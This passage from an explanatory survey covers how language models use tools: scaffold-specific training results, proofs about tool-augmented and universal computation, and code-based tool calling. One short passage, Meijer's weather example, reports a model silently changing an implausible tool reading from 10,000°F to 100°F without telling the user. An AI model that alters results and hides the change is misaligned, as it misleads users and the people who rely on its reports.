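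A model trained with live tools learns inside a particular scaffold, and some of what it learns may be specific to that scaffold's tool names and instructions. Yu and colleagues tested this with three scaffolds: OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant), its lightweight relative ZeroClaw, and OpenAI's Codex. They trained one copy of a model only in ZeroClaw and another in all three, using the same tasks. The table shows the share of ClawEval tasks each copy completed.

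| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in the ZeroClaw scaffold added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three scaffolds gave better results in each of them, including ZeroClaw, than training in ZeroClaw alone. The untrained model also did best in ZeroClaw, which lets developers add their own tools directly, so the size of the gains is better evidence of specialisation than a high score in the training scaffold.

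Bai and colleagues found that narrow training can even make a model worse. They built 243 variants of a scaffold by combining three versions each of five components, including the tool interface and the instructions. They trained some models in one variant and others in 18, then tested them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, which none had seen in training. On JobBench-Easy, a test of professional tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.8% before training, 5.8% after training in one variant and 14.8% after training in 18. On most other tests, training in one variant helped, though usually less than training in many.

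Even varied training doesn't remove the difference in performance between scaffolds. In *Harness-S* (2026), a model trained with several related scaffolds kept its lead over rival methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in its main training scaffold.

A better scaffold can still help a model more than a familiar one. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a personal-assistant model that completed 59.6% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it ran in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The same model completed 73.9% in ZeroClaw, which they describe as the stronger scaffold.

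These experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yu and colleagues argue that developers rarely train open models in the scaffolds where people will use them, and that this widens the gap between open models and the best closed ones.

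## Why can a model do more with tools than without them?

When an agent claims a refund because the price of a television has fallen, its tools help in three ways. Search gives it information that its training could not have included, such as today's price. A code interpreter does calculations that the model might get wrong in text. The calculation here is only a subtraction, but in other tasks it could be a search through millions of possibilities. A third tool submits the claim, which changes something outside the conversation.

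The gain in computation is the hardest to explain. A program's output usually follows from the program and its input, so a model could in principle work it out without running the program. Lin and Xu try to prove that an interpreter still extends what a model can do, in the same paper that reports their experiments on early code use. Their argument starts from the limits of training on text alone.

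### What reinforcement learning on text can reach

Let q(y|x) be the probability that the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, gives answer y to problem x. The model's support on that problem is the set of correct answers for which q(y|x) is above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove that if π is the model after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, then

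supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

The trained model cannot give a correct answer that the base model had no chance of giving, because training can only reward answers that the model produces.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out nothing, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every possible text is in its support. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and define a model's empirical support as only the correct answers whose probability is above a cutoff, ε, which might be 1 in 10,000. Training can raise an answer's probability above ε. Wu and colleagues prove only that answers below it stay improbable if training keeps the model close to its starting point and adds little exploration.

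To estimate what a model can reach, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

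where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

A large k can change how much training appears to have helped. On a set of dice problems, Wu and colleagues' base model scored 0% with one attempt and the trained model 18%. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved every problem too, so training had made rare successes more common. Training can also make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. Across maths and other tests, reinforcement learning enabled a 7-billion-parameter model called Skywork-OR1 to solve 26 new problems but left it unable to solve 86 that it could solve before, while 2,685 stayed within reach.

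### An output no model could guess

Lin and Xu's first theorem is that a model with a tool has a strictly larger support (the set of outputs it can produce with nonzero probability) than the same model without one. Half of the proof is that the model can ignore the tool, so every answer it could give without the tool remains possible.

The other half uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns every input an output of m random bits. Suppose a problem can be solved only by finding the oracle's output for a certain input. A pure-text model has to guess, and since all 2^m outputs are equally likely, it succeeds with probability 2^−m. That is about 1 in 1,000 for m = 10 and about 3 in 10^39 for m = 128, which is far below any useful cutoff. A model with the oracle as a tool writes one call, and the output appears in its context.

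The proof is sound for the oracle, but the oracle's answers are designed to be impossible to guess, whereas a Python interpreter's results follow from the program. The oracle better represents missing information, such as which restaurants have a free table on Friday, which nobody can deduce. Lin and Xu extend the argument to search, where the less predictable a result is, the less likely a model is to write it without the tool.

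The short half of the proof also has a gap, because nothing in the theorem guarantees that a model trained to use tools keeps all its old abilities. The software lets a model ignore a tool, and Cheng and colleagues treat work without tools as the same process with code forbidden. But training changes the model's weights, and the trained model may lose abilities it had before, as their small model did after training only on examples with tools. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *CITI*, had already warned that training a model heavily on the format of tool calls could harm its general performance. This damage is avoidable. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports better tool use with no loss on six general test sets.

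### Ten million checks

Lin and Xu's second argument fits the interpreter better. It concerns the length of an answer. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. In Python, that takes two lines, plus the definition of the check:

```python
for n in range(1, 10_000_001):
    check(n)
```

In prose, the model has to write out each check. At ten tokens per number, checking 10 million numbers would take 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of GPT-5.4. Lin and Xu's experiments limited answers to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 numbers.

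One way to compare models with and without tools is to group together all answers that carry out the same algorithm, however they are worded. A model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens is then the set of algorithms it has some real chance of completing in an answer of at most B tokens. When an algorithm repeats a step many times, a model with a code interpreter can write it as a loop that stays about the same length as the problem grows, while a text-only model has to write out every repetition. Past some problem size, the algorithm is in the feasible support of the model with the interpreter but not of the text-only model.

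Lin and Xu prove that for every token budget, some problem size exceeds it. Their theorem is worded more strongly, to claim that a single problem size gives the tool user the advantage under every budget. No single size could do that, because a text model with a budget of 100 million tokens could finish the ten million checks. The weaker result is enough in practice, since every real budget is finite.

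A more serious limit is that the budget covers only tokens, not running time. Python can run ten million simple checks in seconds. Raising the upper bound to 10^20 adds only a few characters to the program, but at ten million checks per second it would run for about 300,000 years. A model with an interpreter therefore still needs to find an efficient method.

Lin and Xu also use examples to show how much text it takes to work through a calculation in prose, but they do not prove that this much text is always needed. Sometimes a shortcut exists. For example, anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million in one line of text.

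In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give the claim firmer support for particular tasks. They use an abstract model of a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each new token can draw on only a limited amount of information from the earlier text. They prove that, in this model, the number of reasoning tokens needed to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros grows at least in proportion to the string's length. The same holds for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Some problems need far fewer tokens. For example, if each item in a list gives the position of another, following the chain takes one token per step, however long the list is.

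Real models behaved much as the theory predicts. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew from 5 to 101 items. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to compare the ones and zeros in a string of 101 digits, and still got about a quarter of the longer strings wrong.

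An interpreter saves many tokens when the program can describe the data briefly, as the loop does, or read it from a file. Otherwise, the model has to copy the string from its context into the program, which takes tokens in proportion to the string's length. An interpreter can also save tokens by keeping variables between calls. Cheng and colleagues' set-up did this, so the model did not have to retype intermediate results.

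Tools can supply memory as well as calculation. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a memory that stays the same size however much they read. Such a model has a limited number of internal states, so it can produce only a limited range of outputs. The paper proves that it must therefore fail on tasks in which the number of possible answers keeps growing, such as adding ever longer numbers. Neither longer reasoning nor a single tool call solves this problem, but repeated calls to an external memory do. With such a memory, a state space model called Mamba learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and could then add numbers of 1,000 digits. The researchers supplied the method, using training examples that spelled out the procedure step by step.

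### Does the advantage appear in practice?

Lin and Xu tested their account with Qwen3-8B. They trained a version with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with a text-only model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH. Each model made up to 256 attempts per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

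| Test | Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Text only | 63.3% | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | With Python | 78.3% | 90.2% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Text only | 51.8% | 76.1% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | With Python | 68.4% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | Text only | 35.9% | 55.7% | 68.4% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | With Python | 51.3% | 72.3% | 82.0% |

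The model with Python stays ahead of the text model at every number of attempts (k), whereas text-only training often loses its lead as attempts accumulate. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. The Omni-MATH result is much stronger. The model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text model never solved (15.4% of the set) and failed on about 9 that the text model did solve (1.8%).

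The interpreter seems to help even on problems that are poorly suited to calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each Omni-MATH problem with an outline of its solution and rate how far a standard algorithm would solve it, from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a textbook programming exercise). The advantage was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. The grouping depends on one model's ratings, which may be wrong for individual problems.

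One worked example suggests how code helps with problems that seem to call for insight. A polygon has m sides of one length, a, and n sides of another, b, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, is this possible? The model reasoned in text until it had an equation in one unknown, x, which stands for a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

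The model could not solve the equation, so it wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs of numbers for a change of sign, which shows that a solution exists. The program counted 940 such pairs, which is correct because a solution exists exactly when one number is below 6 and the other is above 6, giving 2 × 5 × 94 pairs. The model never found this rule, but it did not need to because the program could check every pair quickly.

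In another case the model used code to test its guess that the answer was √3. It calculated the roots of several equations and then turned to a proof.

The gaps in the table combine the effect of the interpreter with the effect of training, because the model with Python had been through reinforcement learning, while the text model in the pass@k comparison was Qwen3-8B as released. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version on the same problems, but they used it only to compare accuracy during training. The mismatch probably overstates the tool's benefit most at k = 1, where reinforcement learning usually helps. At k = 256 the bias is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues found that when many attempts are allowed, text-only training tends to make more problems unsolvable than it makes newly solvable, so the untrained model may be a stronger baseline than a trained one.

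Checking only final answers adds some noise. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of training by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same search tool before and after reinforcement learning. Some questions needed two linked searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't already know who directed the film has to find the name before looking up the person. The untrained agent answered 77 of 100 such questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts for each. The trained agent answered 81, gaining five and losing one. On questions that needed two separate searches, the total rose from 82 to 86, again with five gained and one lost.

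The gain on linked searches, which Zhai and colleagues call a substantial expansion, looks small next to the 77 questions the untrained agent could already answer. In a control test on mathematics without tools, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so changes of this size can be partly luck. But the ten gains and two losses across both kinds of search question point to a real effect. The agent improved mainly by making better use of what it retrieved, and much less by searching better.

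### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

A model's weights can hold only so many facts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof by counting. A model with W parameters, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are K questions, each with V possible answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. The model needs a different setting for each set, so

W ≥ K × log₂(V) / b

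A model with 16-bit parameters needs at least 1,000,000 × 8/16 = 500,000 parameters to store the birthplaces of a million people, if each birthplace is one of 256 places (8 bits). This minimum grows in proportion to the number of people.

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size can recall any number of facts if it can query a database. The transformer only has to learn how to turn a question into a query, and that rule is the same for every person in the database.

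They confirmed this by training small models on invented biographies. In a talk on the work, Odonnat (2026) showed that the model size needed to recall 95% of the facts grew in proportion to the number of facts without a database, but levelled off with one. Models trained on only a few facts tended to memorise them even when they had the database. After training on more facts, they learned to write queries that also worked on databases they had never seen. Facts that depend on one another were easier to memorise. This matters for applying the result to real knowledge, where people from the same family often share a surname and a birthplace.

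The theorem assumes that the database contains the right answer and that the tool returns it. Either assumption may fail in a web search, and the model then needs enough knowledge of its own to notice. Deployed models need search mainly for information that was never in their training data, not because they lack storage. By the same formula, a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters could in principle store 16 billion facts like a person's birthplace.

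### Acting on the world

A theory about which texts a model can produce does not explain how tools let it affect the world. Lin and Xu extend their oracle argument to agents in games and other environments, on the grounds that a pure-text model would have to guess what it would see after each move. This covers what an agent learns by acting, but not the effects of the action itself. For example, a pure-text model can write a flawless confirmation of a restaurant booking, but it cannot reserve the table.

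A person could carry out the instructions of a model that only produces text. A tool, such as one that makes bookings, removes the need for that person, which saves time and lets the model take many more actions than anyone would want to perform for it.

A model also gets information from using tools. In one of Malach and colleagues' tasks, an agent repairs a faulty program by running it, changing a few files and running it again until the errors are gone. Each new run shows the model what its last change did, which it could otherwise only predict. Mamba models that learned this cycle on programs of up to 16 files could also repair larger ones.

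## Is a model with tools a general-purpose computer?

When OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued in *GPT-4 Plugs In* that they might add little new danger, because developers could already call GPT from any Python program. A commenter on the post wrote that plugins were only a demonstration and that the important news was "a new programming paradigm", in which many of a program's procedures contain an intelligent rule-follower that can call other procedures.

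Ordinary programs follow rules too, but only rules that someone has spelled out exactly. A shop's refund program can check whether 30 days have passed since a purchase, but it can't read a customer's letter, decide whether the written policy covers the complaint, and then call either the refund procedure or the one that asks for a photograph of the damage. A person could do this, but the commenter pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to put people inside software on that scale. The work requires something like a lawyer's skill with rules, and people with that skill are too slow and cost orders of magnitude more than a model.

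The argument assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to use any tool a developer described, but other commenters disputed that assumption. That June, OpenAI released function calling, which gave developers roughly what the commenter had in mind.

### Millidge's natural-language computer

That spring, Beren Millidge (2023) made the stronger claim, in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, that people who built scaffolds had unintentionally reinvented the standard design of a digital computer, in which a processor works through instructions and data held in memory. In this comparison, the scaffolded model works on text instead of bits.

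| Digital computer | Model in a scaffold |
|---|---|
| Processor | The language model |
| Working memory (RAM) | The context window |
| Disk | An external store of text, usually a searchable database |
| Memory controller | The rules for deciding what to fetch from the store |
| Drivers for printers, screens and so on | Plugins and other tools |
| Program | The scaffold code that chains calls to the model |

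Millidge also proposed a unit of work, the natural-language operation, and for the sake of argument set it at about 100 tokens of output. By this measure, GPT-4 performed about one operation a second and GPT-3.5 Turbo about ten. An ordinary processor performs billions of operations a second, though each does far less.

GPT-4's standard context window held 8,000 tokens, four times as many as GPT-3's three years earlier. GPT-5.4, released three years after GPT-4, can take in up to a million, which is nearly seven doublings, compared with two in the earlier period. Speed is harder to compare because newer models often write a great deal before they answer. The 8,000 to 9,000 tokens Gemini 2.5 Pro used to compare ones and zeros amount to 80 to 90 of Millidge's operations. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's speed, that would take eight or nine seconds, while an ordinary processor does the same job in a tiny fraction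 of a second.

It is unclear how many bits of memory a token represents. Millidge counted a token as one bit and likened GPT-4's memory to that of a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. But at that rate the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 holds only one kilobyte, and the Commodore had 64. A commenter objected that a token can take tens of thousands of values and so holds 13 to 17 bits. At 16 bits per token, the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 holds 64 kilobytes. Another commenter replied that text is so predictable that a token carries only about 2.5 bits of information. Millidge accepted that the right unit had yet to be worked out.

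In *Virtual Machinations*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer (2024) divides up the machine differently. He treats the tools as the instruction set and compares the model to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instruction comes next. A real branch predictor works on a program that already exists, whereas the model generates the program as it goes.

### Schuurmans's proof

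"General-purpose" has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one, moves one place left or right and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, implies that a universal Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

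A language model alone is less powerful than a general-purpose computer. Its context window has a maximum length, so it can distinguish only finitely many inputs. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether an external memory would remove this limit, and built a small computer around Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

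The memory is a Python dictionary, which stores values under names and can keep growing. It holds the contents of the tape, the current position on the tape, and a fixed set of prompts that serve as instructions. An entry called "op" contains the prompt to run next. In each cycle, the software:

1. fetches the prompt in "op" and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape;
2. sends the prompt to the model;
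3. picks out the new values in the model's reply and stores them, including a new prompt for "op";
4. repeats the cycle, unless "op" now contains the word "halt".

The prompts make this computer imitate a universal Turing machine with only 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt, and every prompt starts with the same block of worked examples. Suppose the machine is in state A at position 42, where the tape has a 1. Slightly simplified, the rest of the prompt is:

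```text
result = "next: B; write 0; move right"
if 1==1 then result = "next: A; write 1; move right"
$result
```

The software takes the first 1 in the second line from the tape. Since 1 equals 1, the model should return the second string. The software then writes a 1 at position 42, moves to position 43 and keeps A as the next instruction. If the tape had a 0 at position 42, the condition would read "0==1" and the model should return the first string.

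Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts to check. Schuurmans ran all of them with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and the model returned the right string every time. If every possible step is correct, a sequence of any length is correct too, so the combined system can run any program.

Getting 29 correct answers required very terse prompts, and several other models failed. Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if–then–else" reliably, so he used only "if–then". A universal machine with fewer states would have needed three conditions per state, which the model could not manage without a clumsy workaround.

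The model only chooses between two strings according to whether a digit is 1, and a table with 29 rows could do the same job much faster. Schuurmans restricted the surrounding software to simple pattern-matching so that it could not be universal by itself, but the dictionary still supplies the unlimited memory and the loop the unlimited number of steps.

### Universality from plain generation

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledged in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the outside software weakened the earlier result, and they removed the dictionary. In their set-up, the model reads from the front of a long string, its reply is added to the end, and the window moves forward one place. The model later reads back what it wrote, so the string serves as memory.

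This procedure matches a Lag system, a rule-based machine that logicians have known to be universal since 1963. Each rule specifies which symbols to add to the end of the string when it begins with a certain pair of symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues built a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules and found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. They describe the model as unaided, but software still has to store the string and move the window in a way that ordinary text generation does not.

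The method is also slow. If the simulated tape has n symbols, moving one place takes 2n calls to the model to the left and on the order of n³ calls to the right. For a tape of 1,000 symbols, one move to the right could take about a billion calls, or roughly three years at ten calls a second.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow all of them. They then did the same with untrained models, whose weights were random. These models can't follow a prompt in English, so they trained a codebook that translates each symbol of the Lag system into an input for the model and translates the model's outputs back. Above a size that depended on the model's design, the random models applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

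Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training gives a language model "programmability", meaning that people can get the behaviour they want by asking in ordinary language. They also conclude that the model's computing power does not come from training.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. It needs nearly as few steps as transformers of unlimited size. The proof does not show that ChatGPT or Claude is such a transformer.

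### What does universality show?

Very simple devices can be universal. Schuurmans first thought of using Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is universal if the row starts with a suitable endless pattern. If Rule 110 and a random neural network are both universal, universality can't be what made GPT-4 with plugins new.

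The model's reliance on outside storage for unlimited memory is only a minor objection to calling it a general-purpose computer. A laptop's memory is also finite, and people still call it a general-purpose computer because they can add storage when a task needs it. Speed and reliability are more serious problems. A system can be proved universal and still be very slow, as the billion calls for one move show.

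As for dependability, the proofs require every step to be right. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance that n steps all succeed is

(1 − ε)^n

If a model fails on average once in 1,000 steps, a calculation of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Checking each of the 29 prompts once is enough only if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Schuurmans relied on a temperature of zero to ensure this, but Millidge notes that replies can vary even at that setting because of shortcuts graphics chips use to speed up arithmetic.

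Lewandowski and colleagues argue from universality that if a suitable prompt exists for every computable task, a model's failures on reasoning tests cannot come from an inherent limit on what it can compute, and are in principle failures of prompting. This is true in principle but has little practical use, because the suitable prompt might amount to a complete program in an obscure code, and the model might need centuries to run it.

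A model with a code interpreter is a general-purpose computer in the formal sense, because it has access to Python, which is a universal programming language. This is true whatever the model itself can do, so the 2023 claims are interesting only if the model adds something that Python lacks.

### A larger set of instructions

The best reply is that the range of instructions is new. A processor has a fixed list of instructions, such as "add these two numbers". Millidge points out that a model will attempt almost anything a person can describe, and compares this to constantly discovering new logic gates, the basic components of digital circuits. "Summarise this complaint" and "decide whether the policy covers it" can each be a single step in a program.

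Python could do these things in theory, since a language model is itself a program. But no programmer could write by hand the rules for judging whether a letter describes damage in transit. With a model, the programmer can ask for that judgment in a sentence. Lewandowski and colleagues' idea of programmability supports this reply, because it holds that training is valuable for making instructions easy to give.

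Tools add precise instructions to those already available. The refund program can have the model read the letter, use ordinary code to calculate the refund, and then call the payment service. This combination is close to what the commenter on *GPT-4 Plugs In* described. It does not require a universality proof, and such proofs are little evidence of how well it works.

### Millidge's reservations

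Millidge listed several differences between language models and digital computers. Natural-language operations were slow and expensive, though Millidge expected both to improve. They were also unreliable, underspecified and nondeterministic. Programmers can build software in layers because they trust the layers underneath, and Millidge thought individual operations would have to become much more reliable before anyone could do the same with language models.

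Of these problems, unreliability is the easiest to attack. Millidge suggested an equivalent of the error-correcting codes that repair flipped bits in computer memory. A simple version is to run an operation three times and take the majority answer. If each run is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each answer has a 0.95 chance of being correct, a majority vote of three is correct with probability of about 0.993, which raises the chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake from 36% to 86%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A model that misreads an ambiguous letter once will probably misread it again. Voting also works only when answers are easy to compare, as with "refund" or "no refund", because three different summaries have no majority.

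Underspecified instructions are useful because they leave the exact output open, but this also makes their results hard to check. A text has many acceptable summaries, and Millidge notes that nobody has a map from each text to the best one. If the right output were always exact, programmers could more often write an ordinary procedure and would have less need of a model.

Moving exact work to tools removes some errors, but the model can introduce new ones when it reports the results. Meijer gives the example of a weather tool that returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto. The model finds this implausible and tells the user that the temperature is 100°F, without mentioning the change. He proposes hiding the values from the model. The tool's result goes into a variable, the model handles only the variable's name, and the scaffold inserts the value when it displays the answer. Special tools can reveal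 a value when the model needs it. Hiding values stops the model from altering results, but also from noticing that a sensor has broken. It would be better for the model to see the reading and report it as suspicious.

### What a programming medium needs

If universality is too weak a test, a better one is whether people can build large programs from these instructions and trust those programs. That requires composition, abstraction, repeatability and testing. How far existing systems meet these requirements depends on how they perform in practice.

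Composition means that a programmer can combine procedures and predict the result from what each one does. In a refund program, for example, the model must read a letter and output the amount in a format the payment procedure can use. Structured tool calls help with the format, but the model can still get the amount wrong.

Abstraction means giving a procedure a name and some parameters, so that others can use it without knowing how it works. Meijer shows how to define a weather tool in a mixture of English and logical rules. Given a city, the tool calls one tool to find the coordinates, a second to find the right page of the US National Weather Service and a third to fetch the forecast. Any procedure can then call the weather tool in one step. Users can also save a sequence of calls the model has produced and give it to the model as a new tool.

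An abstraction is weaker if it works with only one model. Millidge observed that switching models should be as simple as changing one line of code, but that programs usually contained many prompts and workarounds fitted to a particular model. Early computer programs had the same problem, because programmers wrote each one for a particular machine.

A program can be repeatable without producing identical text each time. Two customers with the same complaint should get the same decision, but the wording of their letters can differ. The program therefore needs to clearly specify which outputs may vary. The decision also has to stay the same when the company that supplies the model replaces it with a newer one.

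Testing is probably the hardest requirement. Schuurmans could check every case because there were only 29, but the refund program might receive any letter a customer can write, so its developer can only test a sample. If 300 randomly chosen letters all produce the right decision, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided that future letters resemble the sample. A customer who writes a letter to trick the model breaks that assumption.

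Meijer hopes to replace some of this testing with proof. The user states a policy in the same logical language as the program, and the model must prove that its program obeys the policy. The language is deliberately simple, to make proofs easier to find and check. Such a proof could guarantee that the program never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever the letter contains and however badly the model misreads it. But nobody can formally define a fair judgement, so the model's fairness in judging the complaint can't be proved this way.

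## Are people and models writing programs through these interfaces?

Since autumn 2025, AI companies have been letting models call tools from inside programs that the models write. Anthropic added this feature to its developer platform in November 2025 and illustrated it with the example of a manager who wants to know which team members overspent their travel budget last quarter. One tool lists the team's 20 members, another returns a person's expenses, and a third gives the spending limit for each level of seniority.

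With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses separately. More than 2,000 expense lines enter the context window, and the model has to add them up in text. With the new feature, it can write one program instead. In simplified form:

```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in expenses)
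    if total > get_travel_limit(person["level"]):
        print(person["name"], total)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. Whenever it calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result to the program. The model receives only what the program prints, which here is two or three names. Anthropic found that this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy also rose a little, for example from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

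Programs also save the model from copying data. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that attaches a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again as an argument of the next call, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program keeps the transcript in a variable instead. Anthropic also suggests storing tool descriptions as files, so that the model opens only the ones it needs. In its example, this cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. That is a single favourable example, so the 37% average is a better guide to whole tasks.

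Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had published much the same idea in September 2025. Varda and Pai argued in *Code Mode* that models write code better than they write tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. In early 2026 Cloudflare applied the method to its own service, which has more than 2,500 operations. Describing each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, more than GPT-5.4's context window. According to Carey's *Code Mode*, the company's MCP server instead offers two tools, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. One runs code that searches the list of operations, and the other runs code that carries them out. The search results and the code use extra tokens, but the descriptions stay the same size however many operations Cloudflare adds. In March 2026 Cloudflare made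 the method the default in its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one connection (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026).

### Do models do better when they write code?

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark. Eleven models did at least as well when they wrote code to call the tools as when they made ordinary calls. The other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the symbol for a line break instead of starting a new line, which crashed their programs. These failures lowered the average score with code across all 14 models to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for ordinary calls.

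Code helped most when a task needed many calls at once. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when a task required up to 70, but it never completed a set of 100. It made all 100 when it used code. The functions in this experiment were stand-ins that only returned their arguments, so the programs never had to handle real results.

Real results matter a great deal. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) built 12 simulated services with 42 working tools, tested three open models on 119 tasks, and checked the state of the services afterwards. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

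| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, with return values described | Code, without those descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

When the tool descriptions covered return values, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls and clearly raised success for two of the models, while Gemma's gain could be chance. Without that information, two of the three models did far worse with code than with ordinary calls. A model that calls a tool directly receives the result before choosing the next step. A model that writes a program has to specify how to process the result before receiving it, so it needs a description of the result's format, such as whether it is a list or a single record. Many tool descriptions, like the one for finding restaurant tables, cover only the arguments.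 Rai wrote the missing descriptions by hand, and developers who want models to program with their tools may have to do the same.

A shell gives the model even more freedom by letting it run any program the machine allows. The Microsoft study *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with narrow tools, 52.9% when it could write programs that used only those tools, and 69.4% with a shell alone. GPT-5.5 scored 45.3%, 45.1% and 67.1%. Adding the narrow tools to the shell brought no detectable gain.

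Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 narrow tools for this test themselves, so gaps in their catalogue may explain part of the shell's lead. On tasks in banking, consulting and law, where the benchmark came with its own tools, the shell led by only 4.8 to 7.4 points. The result also fits poorly with the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning moved a smaller model away from the shell and towards tools built for each service. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where a company can isolate it, and programs limited to approved tools where security rules require a fixed list. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) says he has stopped using MCP with programming agents altogether and prefers ordinary command-line programs and code libraries.

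Anthropic advises against using a program when the model needs to reason about every intermediate result. For example, a program can add up expenses without the model seeing each one, but a model that is judging complaints has to read them.

### Instructions as reusable parts

Agents can now reuse procedures written in English, much as programs reuse procedures written in code. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files for a kind of task, with a main file called SKILL.md. A shop's skill for refunds might contain:

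```text
Refunds for damaged goods
1. Check that the customer bought the item in the last 30 days.
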